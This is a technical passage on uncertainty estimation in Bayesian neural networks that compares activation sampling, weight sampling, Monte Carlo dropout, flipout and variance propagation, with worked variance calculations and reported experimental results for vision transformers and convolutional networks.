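The same unit has weight variances of 0.04 and 0.01. Its activation has variance 0.08 for a token with inputs (1, 2) and 0.17 for a token with inputs (2, 1). The covariance of the two activations is 1 × 2 × 0.04 + 2 × 1 × 0.01 = 0.10, so their correlation is 0.86. Sampling the two activations independently makes this correlation zero. In effect, it replaces the shared weight matrix with a separate one for each position, as in a locally connected layer. *Why bigger is not always better* (2019) derives the covariance of activations separately for convolutional and locally connected networks because sharing weights changes the covariance.

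Averaging over positions makes the error large, as it does with separately sampled convolutional filters. If all 196 tokens are identical, the variance of the average is δ under shared weights and δ/196 with independent draws. For δ = 0.08, the standard deviations are 0.28 and 0.02. Real tokens differ, but if every pair had a correlation of 0.5, the correct variance would still be about 0.5δ, nearly 100 times what independent draws give.

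Some vision transformers classify from a special token instead of averaging all the tokens at the end. This doesn't avoid the problem, because attention, which mixes information between tokens, computes weighted averages in every block.

Independent draws can also make a network look too uncertain. Suppose a later layer subtracts one token's pre-activation from another's to detect an edge. For two identical tokens, the difference is zero under any sampled weights, but independent draws give it a variance of 2δ. We can't correct the final uncertainty by multiplying it by a constant, because the error depends on what the later layers do with the tokens.

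A program could draw the noise for all positions jointly, with the right covariances. For 196 tokens, this requires a covariance matrix of 196 × 196 = 38,416 entries for each output unit, or about 38 million entries for a layer with 1,000 outputs. Drawing the million weights of a 1,000 × 1,000 layer is simpler, and one draw per image correlates the noise across positions correctly. Flipout, a method from Wen and colleagues, makes separate weight perturbations for each image computationally practical by flipping the signs of a shared perturbation.

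The choice affected accuracy in an experiment with vision transformers. In *Improving the Behaviour of Vision Transformers with Token-consistent Stochastic Layers*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2021) multiplied each hidden channel in the feed-forward layers of DeiT-S, a small vision transformer trained on ImageNet, by a random factor between 0 and 2. In one version, all tokens in an image shared the factors. They compared this version with dropout, which draws separately for each token, and set the dropout rate to match the mean and variance of the noise. After 30 epochs of fine-tuning, accuracy in a single noisy pass was 72.9% with shared factors and 76.2% with dropout.

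Popovic and colleagues were surprised that noise shared across tokens disturbed the network more than noise drawn separately for each token. One explanation, based on the covariance formula, is that independent disturbances partly cancel wherever the network combines tokens. They also measured calibration, averaging 50 passes and applying temperature scaling. The ECE was 0.010 with shared factors and 0.014 with separate factors, compared with 0.026 for the original network with temperature scaling alone. Sharing the factors lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. The experiment provides little information about epistemic uncertainty, because they chose the width of the noise by hand instead of estimating it from the data.

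### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout adds noise to units without reference to a posterior. During training, it sets each unit to zero with probability p, the dropout rate, and usually divides the rest by 1 − p to keep the average activation unchanged. Practitioners normally turn dropout off after training, but Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on, runs the image through the network T times and averages the probabilities.

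For a fully connected layer, this is the same as sampling weights. Dropping a unit has the same effect as setting all its outgoing weights to zero. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, write the random weights as

W = M · diag(z)

where M holds the trained weights and each entry of z is 1 for a unit that stays and 0 for one that drops out. Take the unit with inputs 1 and 2 and weights 0.5 and −0.25, and a dropout rate of one half. After the division by 1 − p, the two inputs contribute 1 and −1 if they stay. The pre-activation is 1 or −1 with probability 1/4 each and 0 otherwise, so its variance is 0.5. In general the variance is p/(1−p) Σ_i a_i² w_i².

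Gal and Ghahramani put this distribution into the variational objective and showed that the KL term approximately reduces to weight decay. Training a network with dropout and weight decay is therefore already a form of variational inference, so Monte Carlo dropout requires no retraining and no second parameter per weight. Its distribution also contains correlations that a diagonal Gaussian lacks, because dropping a unit sets all its outgoing weights to zero together.

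They demonstrated the benefit on about 200 measurements of atmospheric carbon dioxide from Mauna Loa in Hawaii. Far beyond the end of the data, a network with dropout switched off predicted an implausible value with high confidence. Leaving dropout on still gave an implausible prediction, but with a wide range of uncertainty.

The main weakness of the Bayesian reading is the dropout rate, p. Epistemic uncertainty should shrink as training data accumulate, but basic Monte Carlo dropout uses a p fixed before training. With the same weights and p, the noise is as large after a million training images as after a hundred. Training can make the output less sensitive to the noise by adjusting the weights, but p doesn't measure how well the data determine any particular weight. People often choose p for performance, as Sankararaman, Wang and Fang (2022) did in *BayesFormer* when they picked from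 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2 using validation data.

### Where the masks go

Dropout has the same problem with shared weights as activation sampling. In *Bayesian Convolutional Neural Networks with Bernoulli Approximate Variational Inference* (2015), Gal and Ghahramani applied dropout to every element of a convolution's output, which gives each pairing of a filter with an image patch its own random variable. A filter can then be present at one position and absent at the next, which no single setting of the shared weights can reproduce. Dropping the filter's output across the entire image would correspond to one draw of the shared weights.

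The element-by-element version can still be useful. Gal and Ghahramani found that the usual shortcut of switching dropout off at test time worked badly after convolutional layers, and that averaging passes with dropout left on solved the problem. Averaging improved accuracy, but this doesn't show that the spread between passes measures uncertainty about the filters.

Researchers had a similar argument about recurrent networks, which apply the same weights at every step of a sequence. According to *Survey of Dropout Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2019), the natural Bayesian approach keeps one dropout mask (the pattern of zeros) for the whole sequence, and changing the mask at each step prevents the network from keeping long-term memory. *A Theoretically Grounded Application of Dropout in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2015) found no difference between fixed and changing masks when dropout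 affected only the inputs and outputs, so fixing the mask may matter mostly for the recurrent connections.

*Pushing the bounds of dropout* (2018) disputes that the Bayesian view favors shared masks. Separate masks also fit the variational framework if each time step has its own random factor in both the prior and the approximate posterior. The mathematics is sound, but the new model treats the weights at each step as separate quantities. A convolution treated the same way would again have separate filters at each position, and their errors would cancel when averaged. Fitting the framework therefore does not ensure that a method represents uncertainty about one shared filter.

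Using dropout in a transformer also requires choosing which parts of each block to mask. Sankararaman and colleagues derived their choice from the rule that dropout must remove whole rows of a weight matrix. Attention uses three matrices, called query, key and value, and normally gives all three the same input. BayesFormer applies a separate mask to that input for each matrix and removes a dropout step that standard transformers apply later in the attention calculation. Because each matrix serves all tokens, its mask must also be the same for every token if a pass is to represent one set of weights. The tests covered language tasks, and the gain was small on one of them, judging whether sentences are grammatical (a score of 63.3 against 62.1). They don't show whether the new placement gives better uncertainty estimates on images.

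### Learning the dropout rate

To avoid a fixed dropout rate, Kingma and colleagues introduced variational dropout, which replaces the zeros and ones with Gaussian noise and learns its strength. It multiplies each input to a layer by a random factor with mean 1 and variance α. Setting α = p/(1−p) matches ordinary dropout at rate p. A rate of 0.5 corresponds to α = 1, and a rate of 0.2 to α = 0.25.

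They gave two readings of this noise as uncertainty about weights. In one, each weight has its own independent Gaussian with mean θ_ij and variance αθ²_ij, and activation sampling gives

γ_j = Σ_i a_i θ_ij and δ_j = α Σ_i a_i² θ²_ij

The weights leaving unit i can each have an independent random factor, or they can all share a single factor s_i, so that w_ij = s_i θ_ij. Each pre-activation has the same mean and variance either way, but the correlations between a layer's outputs differ. Two output units with the same θ values receive the same noise if the factors are shared and independent noise if they aren't.

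Learning α requires a prior over the weights. Kingma and colleagues showed that standard dropout training, which adjusts θ only to fit the data, is consistent only with the log-uniform prior, p(w) ∝ 1/|w|. Under this prior, the KL term depends on α but not on θ. By their approximation, reducing the dropout rate from 0.5 to 0.2 raises the KL term by 0.73 nats per weight, so a lower rate improves the objective only where the added precision improves the fit by more than that. Each layer, unit or even weight can have its own learned α. Kingma and colleagues capped α at 1 because larger values led to poor solutions that were hard to escape during training.

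On MNIST and CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes), learned dropout rates gave classification errors equal to or lower than fixed rates, with the biggest gains in small networks. The best variant divided the KL term by three, which departs from the Bayesian objective. Kingma and colleagues did not test whether the learned noise identified wrong answers.

The prior turned out to be a serious problem. It gives the same mass to every tenfold range of |w|, such as 0.001 to 0.01 or 1 to 10. There are infinitely many such ranges on the way down to zero, so the total mass is infinite. Statisticians sometimes use such "improper" priors because multiplying by the likelihood can make the total finite. *Variational Gaussian Dropout is not Bayesian* (2017) proved that the total generally remains infinite here.

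A classifier with one weight shows why. If the probability of malignancy is 1/(1 + e^(−xw)), a weight near zero gives each training label a probability of about ½. With N images, the likelihood near zero is about (½)^N, which is positive for any finite N, so an infinite mass multiplied by it is still infinite. The same argument applies to standard networks with ReLU or sigmoid units.

The approximate posterior therefore has no true posterior to approximate. Kingma and colleagues had justified the prior by its resemblance to the way computers store floating-point numbers, which have a finite range. But *Variational Bayesian dropout* (2018) found that replacing it with a proper prior of that kind leads to "severely pathological inferences". *Structured Bayesian Pruning via Log-Normal Multiplicative Noise* (2017) reported a related failure with a different noise distribution, where the objective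 was highest when the network ignored the data. Variational dropout can still be a good way to train a network, but its noise level needs testing before anyone treats it as epistemic uncertainty. The objection doesn't affect activation sampling itself, which works just as well with an ordinary Gaussian prior.

### One random scale per unit

Trinh, Kaski and Heinonen (2020), in *Scalable Bayesian neural networks by layer-wise input augmentation*, put the uncertainty on units deliberately. They train the weights U in the ordinary way and multiply each input node of a layer by a random scale z. A node is one input feature in a fully connected layer and one input channel in a convolutional layer. The weights this implies are

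W = U · diag(z)

The formula has the same form as the one for Monte Carlo dropout, but z takes continuous values and training learns its distribution.

This makes the posterior far smaller. ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network, has about 26 million weights but only 24,579 nodes. A diagonal Gaussian over the weights adds about 26 million standard deviations, while a mean and a standard deviation for every node add only about 49,000 numbers. The smaller size makes a richer distribution practical. Trinh and colleagues use a mixture of several Gaussians and train each on its own share of every batch, so that the components learn different solutions.

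Each channel has one random scale, which applies at every position in the image. A single set of convolutional filters could therefore produce the same outputs, and the noise doesn't cancel as it does with independent draws.

Trinh and colleagues tested progressively larger versions of a simple convolutional network on small images of clothing. The error of diagonal Gaussian variational inference grew markedly once the network had more than 165,000 parameters, while the error of the node-based version kept falling. On a toy regression problem with 30 data points, the diagonal Gaussian version also collapsed as they added layers, but the node-based version still fit the data. These results suggest that a small posterior avoids some of the overpruning seen in large diagonal Gaussian networks.

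The drawback is that the posterior can represent only some kinds of uncertainty. All the weights leaving a node are multiplied by the same scale, so the ratio between any two of them is fixed. If the training images don't determine the shape of a filter within one channel, no choice of scales can represent that uncertainty. The posterior covers only how strongly the layer should use each channel, with everything else fixed at its trained value.

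### Which noise corresponds to a weight posterior

Noise on units corresponds to a distribution over weights if a single set of weights could have produced every activation in the forward pass and the distribution of those weights doesn't depend on the image. That distribution is an approximate posterior only if it also comes from fitting a valid Bayesian model to the training data.

| Method | Could one set of weights produce the whole pass? | What sets the spread | Approximate weight posterior? |
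|---|---|---|---|
| Activation sampling, fully connected layers | Yes | A learned variance for each weight | Yes |
| Activation sampling, separate noise per position | No | A learned variance for each weight | Only at a single position |
| Monte Carlo dropout, fully connected layers | Yes | A rate chosen in advance | Yes, but a crude one |
| Monte Carlo dropout, separate mask per position | No | A rate chosen in advance | Only for a model with untied weights |
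| Variational dropout with the log-uniform prior | Yes in fully connected layers | A learned rate | No, because no proper posterior exists |
| Shared random factors in DeiT-S | Yes | A width chosen in advance | No |
| Node-based networks | Yes, including convolutions | A learned distribution for each node | Yes, over scales only |

Some recent networks have random activations without any uncertainty about weights. *Variational Neurons in Transformers for Language Modeling* (2026) replaces the feed-forward part of each transformer block with a unit that uses its input h to compute the mean μ(h) and standard deviation σ(h) of a Gaussian, samples a hidden state from that Gaussian and turns it into an activation. The weights that compute μ and σ are fixed. The network can learn to use more noise for some inputs than for others, but σ(h) is itself an output of a single trained network, so it may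 be too small on an input unlike anything in training.

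## Variance and cost of the two kinds of sampling

Training uses random draws to estimate a gradient, and noise in that gradient slows learning. Activation sampling makes the gradient much less noisy than weight sampling does. In prediction, the classifier averages class probabilities over the draws for one image. Activation sampling has no such advantage there, and in a vision transformer it can take more computation than weight sampling.

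A method can also need little compute for training and a lot for prediction, or the reverse. *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) notes that Hamiltonian Monte Carlo does most of its computation during training, while other methods shift more of it to extra forward passes during prediction. A hospital that trains its classifier once would have to run those extra passes on every image.

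### Why larger batches stop helping

The data term of the variational objective sums the expected log-likelihoods of all N training images. Each training step estimates this sum from a batch of B images as (N/B) Σ_i L_i, where L_i = log p(y_i|x_i,w) is the log-likelihood of image i under the sampled weights w.

The variance of a sum is the sum of the variances plus the covariances of all pairs. A batch contains B images and B(B−1) ordered pairs, so

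Var = (N²/B²) [B Var(L_i) + B(B−1) Cov(L_i, L_j)]

= N² [(1/B) Var(L_i) + ((B−1)/B) Cov(L_i, L_j)]

Increasing the batch size B shrinks the first term. The factor (B−1)/B in the second term approaches 1, so the covariance remains even for very large batches.

When all the images share one weight draw, the covariance equals the variance, from one draw to the next, of the average log-likelihood over the training set, so it can't be negative. Some networks drawn from the approximate posterior are better overall than others, and a batch of any size is evaluated on only one of them.

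Suppose each image's term has variance 1 and the covariance between two images' terms is 0.01, leaving out the factor N². With a shared draw, the variance of the batch estimate is 0.0110 for 1,000 images and 0.0101 for 10,000, so ten times the computation reduces it by 8%. With independent noise for each image, the covariance is zero, and the same increase in batch size reduces the variance from 0.001 to 0.0001.

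The same algebra applies to each component of the gradient the optimizer uses. Activation sampling draws new noise for every image, so its gradient variance falls in proportion to 1/B.

### Less noise from a single image

Activation sampling also improves the gradient for a single image. Let g_j be the derivative of the log-likelihood with respect to pre-activation b_j, which backpropagation supplies. For the variance σ²_ij of one weight, the two methods estimate the gradient as

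- weight sampling: g_j a_i ε_ij / (2σ_ij)
- activation sampling: g_j a_i² ζ_j / (2√δ_j)

In a layer with 1,000 inputs, ε_ij is one of 1,000 random numbers that determine b_j. The weights affect g_j only through the pre-activations. Given b_j, the expected value of ε_ij is a_i σ_ij ζ_j / √δ_j, and substituting this into the weight-sampling formula gives exactly the activation-sampling formula. Activation sampling thus replaces ε_ij with its average given b_j. If all 1,000 inputs contribute equally, this removes 99.9% of the variance of ε_ij.

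This second advantage applies only to the parameters that control the spread of the weights. For a weight's mean μ_ij, both methods estimate the gradient from one image as g_j a_i, and the estimates have the same distribution.

### The 2015 measurements

Kingma and colleagues measured both effects on MNIST. They trained a fully connected network with three hidden layers, using variational dropout with independent noise on each weight. After 10 epochs (3% test error) and after 100 epochs (1.3%), they compared the gradients from batches of 1,000 images with the gradient for the full training set. The table gives the variance of the batch gradients.

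| Source of noise | Top layer, 10 epochs | Top layer, 100 epochs | Bottom layer, 10 epochs | Bottom layer, 100 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation sampling | 7,800 | 1,200 | 190 | 110 |
| Separate weight draw per image | 14,000 | 2,600 | 430 | 250 |
| One weight draw per batch | 49,000 | 4,300 | 850 | 330 |
| No noise | 2,800 | 59 | 130 | 9 |

In the top layer after 10 epochs, a shared weight draw had a variance of 49,000, about six times that of activation sampling. Shared and separate weight draws differ only in the covariance term, which therefore accounted for 35,000 of this variance, or about 70%. A larger batch would not have removed that part. After 100 epochs, the covariance term's share had fallen to about 40%, so sharing a draw did the most harm early in training.

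Drawing separate weights for each image gave about twice the variance of activation sampling in every column, because activation sampling uses fewer random numbers. After 100 epochs, activation sampling's top-layer variance was still 20 times that of a network without noise.

In a second test, all the weights leaving a unit shared one random factor. This makes activation sampling the same as sampling weights separately for each image, so any difference from a single draw shared across images comes only from the covariance. After 10 epochs, the top-layer variance was 310,000 with a shared draw and 29,000 with activation sampling.

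Kingma and colleagues reported that an epoch took 7.4 seconds with activation sampling and 1,635 seconds with weight sampling, about 220 times as long. Their weight sampling drew separate weights for every image. They gave no time for the usual practice of sharing one draw across the batch, so their result doesn't show that activation sampling is faster than ordinary weight sampling.

### Separate weights on modern hardware

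Sampling separate weights for each image was slow in 2015, partly because the software couldn't process them together. *BayesAdapter*, by Deng, Zhang and colleagues, revisited the idea under the name exemplar reparameterization. For a fully connected layer, it uses a batched matrix product, which multiplies every image by its own weight matrix in one call to the graphics card. For a convolution, it stacks the channels of all the images into one image and runs a grouped convolution, which applies each image's filters only to that image's channels. Both methods use the same number of multiplications as sharing one draw of the weights across all the images.

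Deng and colleagues timed a Bayesian ResNet-50 on ImageNet in batches of 32. A training step with the method they tested took about as long as one with activation sampling or flipout, and used less memory than either. They attribute the memory saving to the extra set of feature maps (the grids of activations that a convolution produces) that the other two methods have to compute and store.

The memory saving depends on the layer. An early 3 × 3 convolution in ResNet-50 has 64 input and 64 output channels on a 56 × 56 grid, so a separate set of weights for one image takes 36,864 numbers and an extra feature map takes 200,704. Near the end of the network, the same type of layer has 512 input and 512 output channels on a 7 × 7 grid, so the weights take 2.4 million numbers and the feature map takes 25,088. A transformer layer with 768 inputs and 768 outputs per token has 589,824 weights and produces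 150,528 output values for 196 tokens, so the memory result may not carry over to vision transformers.

Deng and colleagues also measured the gradient variance in a toy model with one convolutional layer, over 500 runs. A shared draw typically gave more than 100 times the variance of separate draws. They fixed the input and target output, so all of this variance came from the weights. In real training, the choice of images adds variance that separate draws don't remove, and the ratio is smaller, as in the MNIST results.

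Exemplar reparameterization keeps the correlations between positions because it samples one set of filters per image and uses it at every position. It also works with any approximate posterior that can be sampled, while activation sampling needs a formula for the distribution of the pre-activations.

### Flipout, step by step

Flipout shares one weight perturbation across the batch but changes its signs for each image. Wen and colleagues assume that the perturbations of different weights are independent and that each is symmetrically distributed around zero. A diagonal Gaussian posterior meets both assumptions. Under them, flipping the signs of any perturbations leaves their joint distribution unchanged, provided the choice of flips doesn't depend on the perturbations.

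The program first draws one perturbation Δŵ_ij for every weight. For each image n it then draws a random sign s_ni (+1 or −1) for each input and a random sign r_nj for each output. The image's own perturbation is

Δw_nij = Δŵ_ij s_ni r_nj

The earlier unit has inputs 1 and 2, weight means 0.5 and −0.25, and weight standard deviations 0.2 and 0.1. If the shared perturbation is +0.2 for the first weight and +0.1 for the second, the pre-activation changes by 0.2 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.4 when all signs are positive. If the output sign is flipped, the change is −0.4. If only one of the input signs is flipped, the two contributions cancel. Over all the sign combinations, the change is 0.4 a quarter of the time, −0.4 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise. The variance of the change is 0.08, which in this example equals the value implied by the weight variances.

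One sign per input and one per output is enough to avoid building a separate weight matrix for every image. If X holds the batch's inputs, W̄ the mean weights, ΔŴ the shared perturbation, and S and R the signs, the pre-activations are

X W̄ + ((X ∘ S) ΔŴ) ∘ R

where ∘ multiplies matching entries. The program flips the signs of the inputs, multiplies by the shared perturbation, flips the signs of the outputs and adds the result to the ordinary product. This takes two matrix products instead of one, so a training step costs about twice as much as with a shared draw if the products run one after the other. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs and a batch of 128, the program draws a million Gaussian numbers and 256,000 signs. Wen and colleagues also found that they could reuse the same signs for every batch without hurting performance.

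The images still share the sizes of the perturbations, so flipout doesn't make them fully independent. Wen and colleagues split the variance of the batch gradient into three parts:

- α is the variance of the gradient from a single image, including both the choice of image and the weight noise.
- β is the covariance between images that comes from sharing the signs.
- γ is the covariance that comes from sharing the underlying perturbation and remains after averaging over the signs.

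The gradient variances are then

- independent draws: α/B
- a shared draw: α/B + ((B−1)/B)(β + γ)
- flipout: α/B + ((B−1)/B) γ

Flipout removes β but not γ, so its variance must eventually level off too. We can expect γ to be small because any effect proportional to the perturbation reverses when the signs flip and averages to zero, which leaves only effects that depend on the perturbation's size. But the size of γ doesn't follow from the theorem, so Wen and colleagues measured the variance directly.

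The experiments used partly trained networks with strong noise, setting each weight's standard deviation equal to the weight's magnitude. The networks included a fully connected one on MNIST, a deep convolutional one on CIFAR-10 and a recurrent one on text. When all examples in a batch shared one weight draw, the gradient variance stopped falling at a batch size between 100 and 1,000. With flipout, it kept falling in inverse proportion to batch size across the tested range, from 1 to about 8,200. On the fully connected network, activation sampling had even lower variance than flipout.

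The gain in training time was smaller. With batches of 8,192, flipout needed about a third as many steps as a shared draw, but each step took about twice as long, so training was about 1.5 times faster overall. In batches well below 100, α/B makes up most of the variance and flipout has little covariance to remove, so doubling the time per step probably isn't worthwhile.

Flipout preserves the correlations between positions that activation sampling loses, provided it draws the signs once per image so that all the image's tokens use the same perturbed weight matrix. For the two tokens with inputs (1, 2) and (2, 1), the covariance of the pre-activations is then 0.10, as with ordinary weight sampling. If a program instead treats each token as a separate row of the batch and draws separate signs for each row, the covariance incorrectly becomes zero, as with activation sampling.

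### Several draws per training step

Averaging over several shared draws at each step also reduces the covariance term. With S draws, the term falls to 1/S of its size, but the computation grows by a factor of S. Training on several graphics cards gives part of this reduction without extra computation. If G cards each process their own part of the batch with their own weight draw, the covariance term falls to about 1/G of its size. Wen and colleagues confirmed that separate draws on four cards gave lower gradient variance than a single shared draw, though flipout reduced it further.

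Özdemir, Streit and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling Parallelism for Fast and Efficient Bayesian Learning*, measured how much time and memory multiple draws take. They trained a small six-layer vision transformer on CIFAR-10, with a diagonal Gaussian posterior for all the weights. With 16 draws per step, an epoch took about 1.5 minutes without distributing the work. On their 40 GB A100 cards, 16 draws did not fit in memory with a batch of 1,024 images, so runs on one card needed a batch of 256 or smaller.

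One solution sends the same images to every card, has each card make its own draws, and then averages the gradients across cards. When the number of draws and cards increased together from 1 to 16, the time per epoch stayed nearly constant. For a fixed total of 16 draws, dividing the images among the cards was faster per epoch, because repeating the images on every card means loading them several times.

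Each card cropped and flipped the repeated images differently, so the network learned more per epoch, and both approaches took about the same time to reach a given accuracy. Calibration was better with repeated images. On 16 cards with a total batch of 2,048, the calibration error was 0.053, compared with 0.153 when the cards divided the images. The extra variety in the images probably explains much of this difference, so Özdemir and colleagues don't show that drawing more weight samples by itself improves calibration.

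Estimating the KL term by sampling can make memory a much tighter limit. On an 11 GB card with batches of 32, Nazarovs and colleagues could fit 89 draws for DenseNet-121 but only 5 for VGG-16, a convolutional network with far more weights. Their reparameterization of the KL term allowed 1,000 or more. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-50 trained with 100 draws was more accurate at every confidence threshold than one trained with 17, the most that fit without the reparameterization. The benefit was less clear on brain scans. Going from 1 draw to 100 raised accuracy by 1 to 7 percentage points at thresholds from 0.5 to 0.9, but there were only 88 validation scans, and the standard deviations across repeated runs were as large as 5 points.

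### How many draws does a prediction need?

For one image in a fully connected network, sampling weights and sampling activations give the same distribution of predicted probabilities. Their averages over M draws therefore have the same standard error, s/√M, where s is the standard deviation of the sampled probabilities. For s = 0.2, the standard error is 0.10 with 4 draws and 0.02 with 100.

Activation sampling's two advantages in training don't apply at prediction time. Prediction has no batch average whose variance a shared weight draw could increase, and no gradient to which the weight noise ε_ij could add variance. A clinic that switches from weight sampling to activation sampling therefore needs just as many draws for the same precision.

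In convolutional and transformer layers, independent noise at each position can make the standard deviation across draws too small. The average then converges after fewer draws, but to the wrong value, because the program is averaging over the wrong distribution. Comparing two runs with different random seeds won't reveal the error, since both converge to the same value.

Using few draws also biases the epistemic term of the entropy decomposition downward. This term is the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the sampled predictions. The average entropy is correct in expectation for any number of draws M, but the entropy of the averaged prediction tends to be too low. With a single draw, the two are equal and the term is always zero. When the networks disagree only slightly, the term's expected value is about (M−1)/M of the true value, or 75% with 4 draws and 97%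 with 30. Two images with different numbers of draws therefore shouldn't be compared on this term without a correction.

The number of draws needed for a decision depends on how close the image is to the threshold. Suppose a clinic answers automatically when the probability is at least 0.80, and the standard deviation across draws is 0.2. If the true posterior predictive probability is 0.85, it takes about 62 draws before the 95% margin of error is smaller than the distance to the threshold. If it is 0.81, it takes about 1,540. Using the same number of draws for every image therefore wastes time on images far from the threshold and leaves the answer for borderline images partly to chance.

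*When Has a Bayesian Neural Network Sampled Enough?* (Denoodt and Hess, 2026) gives a rule for when to stop sampling. After each draw, the program updates an interval for the average probability of each class, and it stops when the leading class's interval lies entirely above all the others. The paper uses confidence sequences, which are intervals that contain the true averages at all stages simultaneously with a probability of at least 95%. Ordinary 95% intervals wouldn't justify this rule, because checking them repeatedly raises the chance of a false result.

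They tested the rule on 1,000 CIFAR-100 images with a ResNet-18 and a diagonal Laplace approximation over all its weights. The reference was an average over 1,000 separate draws. The program checked the intervals at eight points between 16 and 200 draws. Half of the images needed 24 draws or fewer, and the average was 48.6 draws per image.

| Draws per image | Time per image on an A100 | Same top class as the reference |
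|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.125 s | 98.4% |
| 136 | 0.566 s | 99.8% |
| 200 | 0.813 s | 99.8% |
| Adaptive, 48.6 on average | 0.253 s | 99.8% |

The adaptive time includes 0.055 seconds for computing the intervals. The rule reached a decision for 89.9% of the images, and the class matched the reference in all of them. For the others, the program returned the leading class after 200 draws, without a guarantee.

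The guarantee covers only the error from using a finite number of draws. The network classified 79% of the test images correctly, and more draws can't correct a poor approximate posterior. The posterior here was very narrow, with a standard deviation of at most about 0.002 per weight, so a wider one might need more draws. Denoodt and Hess also derive a stopping rule for probability thresholds, which is closer to what referral needs, but their experiments tested only the choice of the top class.

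It usually takes fewer draws to reach stable accuracy than to estimate probabilities precisely. In Deng and colleagues' tests on ImageNet, individual networks drawn from the posterior classified fewer than 74% of the images correctly. Averaging their predictions raised accuracy above 76% before 20 draws, with little improvement after that. But when accuracy levels off, each image's probability may still not be accurate enough to compare with a threshold.

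### Counting operations in a vision transformer

Activation sampling generally needs fewer random numbers than weight sampling, but the saving is much smaller in a vision transformer. ViT-Base, a common medium-sized model, processes a standard image as 196 patch tokens. In one of its layers with 768 inputs and 768 outputs, sampling the weights once takes 768 × 768 = 589,824 random numbers. Activation sampling takes one for each output of each token, or 196 × 768 = 150,528, about 3.9 times fewer.

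One weight draw can serve a whole batch, while activation sampling needs new random numbers for every image. For four images, activation sampling needs 602,112 numbers, slightly more than the weight draw. Both counts scale with the output width, so the break-even batch size is the number of inputs divided by the number of tokens, 768/196, or about 3.9 images.

Activation sampling also needs a second matrix product for the variances. For one image, each product takes 196 × 768 × 768, or about 116 million, multiplications. Weight sampling needs one such product, plus 589,824 multiplications to turn random numbers into weights. Activation sampling therefore roughly doubles the arithmetic but uses about 439,000 fewer random numbers. The effect on running time is harder to predict, because graphics cards have special circuits for matrix products, while the speed of generating and storing random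 weights often depends on memory.

The next table compares the four training methods for this layer with a batch of 32 images.

| Method | Gaussian numbers drawn | Matrix products | Gradient variance in larger batches | Correct correlations between tokens? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One weight draw per batch | 0.59 million | 1 | Levels off | Yes |
| Separate weight draw per image | 18.9 million | 1, batched | Falls as 1/B | Yes |
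| Activation sampling, separate noise per token | 4.8 million | 2 | Falls as 1/B, but for a different model | No |
| Flipout | 0.59 million, plus 49,152 signs | 2 | Fell as 1/B in tests on other networks | Yes |

With weight sampling, a deployed system can also sample its networks in advance and store them. For ViT-Base, which has about 86 million weights, 30 networks take roughly 10 GB at 32-bit precision.

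The comparison reverses for the final classification layer, which processes one feature vector per image. With 768 inputs and 1,000 classes, each weight draw takes 768,000 random numbers, while each activation draw takes 1,000. If only this layer is uncertain, the program needs to run the rest of the network and compute each logit's mean and variance only once. Thirty activation draws then take 30,000 random numbers and no further matrix products. Activation sampling is also exact here, so it is the obvious choice for such a model.

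### Time per image

When the whole network is uncertain, running it repeatedly takes most of the time. Denoodt and Hess's times come to about 4 milliseconds per draw, whether they used 30 draws or 200. *Streamlining Prediction in Bayesian Deep Learning* (2024) timed sampled predictions from a ViT-Base on CIFAR-10 at 191 milliseconds with a Laplace approximation and 208 milliseconds with variational inference, while one version of its own sampling-free method took about as long as a single ordinary pass. Even with a simple fully connected network on MNIST, sampling took 99 and 190 milliseconds, respectively. That network needs far less arithmetic than ViT-Base, so much of the time probably went into overhead such as drawing weights and starting each pass.

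Larger models show the same pattern. *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (2026) compared methods on language models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The sampling methods used 10 draws, each requiring a forward pass through the entire network, and had much higher latency than single-pass methods.

These times are for weight sampling. Deng and colleagues timed both kinds of sampling only for training steps, where exemplar reparameterization and activation sampling took about equally long. Activation sampling needs as many passes as weight sampling for the same precision, so it can't be much faster in prediction unless drawing the weights takes a large part of each pass.

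A clinic can wait 0.8 seconds per image, but a car camera running at 30 frames per second leaves only 33 milliseconds per frame. At 4 milliseconds per draw, that allows only about 8 draws, even on a data-center graphics card with the small images of CIFAR-100. If the sampled probabilities have a standard deviation of 0.2, the average of 8 draws has a standard error of 0.07.

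## Single-pass methods that replace sampling

Variance propagation avoids the trade-off between speed and the number of draws. The image goes through the network once, but each layer receives a mean and a variance for every activation instead of a single number. A formula turns these into the mean and variance of the layer's output. After the last layer, each logit has a mean and a variance, which the program converts into class probabilities. However, most of the formulas are approximations, and extra computing time does not reduce their error the way drawing more networks reduces sampling error.

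The idea goes back at least to 1999, when Frey and Hinton derived formulas for Gaussian inputs, according to Wieczorek and colleagues. Postels and colleagues used such formulas in 2019 to replace the repeated passes of Monte Carlo dropout. Most of this work covered simple stacks of linear layers and activation functions. Transformers also have attention, residual connections and normalization layers, each of which needs its own rule. *Streamlining Prediction in Bayesian Deep Learning*, published in 2025, supplied a full set of rules, in a method now called Streamlining. Calibrated Variance Propagation (CVP), which Wieczorek and colleagues introduced in 2026, replaces two of those rules and adds a calibration step.

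### Linear layers

In activation sampling, the inputs to a layer are fixed numbers once the program has drawn them. In variance propagation, they are uncertain from the second layer on. Let input i have mean m_i and variance v_i, and let weight w_ij have mean μ_ij and variance σ²_ij. Leaving out the bias, the pre-activation has

mean = Σ_i m_i μ_ij

variance = Σ_i (m_i² σ²_ij + μ²_ij v_i + σ²_ij v_i)

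The first term in the variance comes from uncertainty in the weights, applied to the average input. It is the same δ_j as in activation sampling. The second term comes from uncertainty in the inputs, passed through the average weights, and the third comes from the two uncertainties combined.

The unit used earlier has inputs 1 and 2, weight means 0.5 and −0.25, and weight variances 0.04 and 0.01. With fixed inputs, its pre-activation has a variance of 0.08. If each input also has a variance of 0.1, the second term adds 0.031 and the third adds 0.005, for a total of 0.116. The same rule works for convolutions.

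The rule assumes that each weight is independent of the layer's inputs, which a diagonal Gaussian posterior guarantees in a network with separate weights in each layer. It also assumes that the inputs are independent of one another, which is usually false. Suppose two units in one layer both copy the same uncertain value, which has a variance of 1. If the next layer computes their sum and their difference, the sum has a variance of 4 and the difference has a variance of 0. Variance propagation gives 2 for both because it stores only each unit's variance and no covariances.

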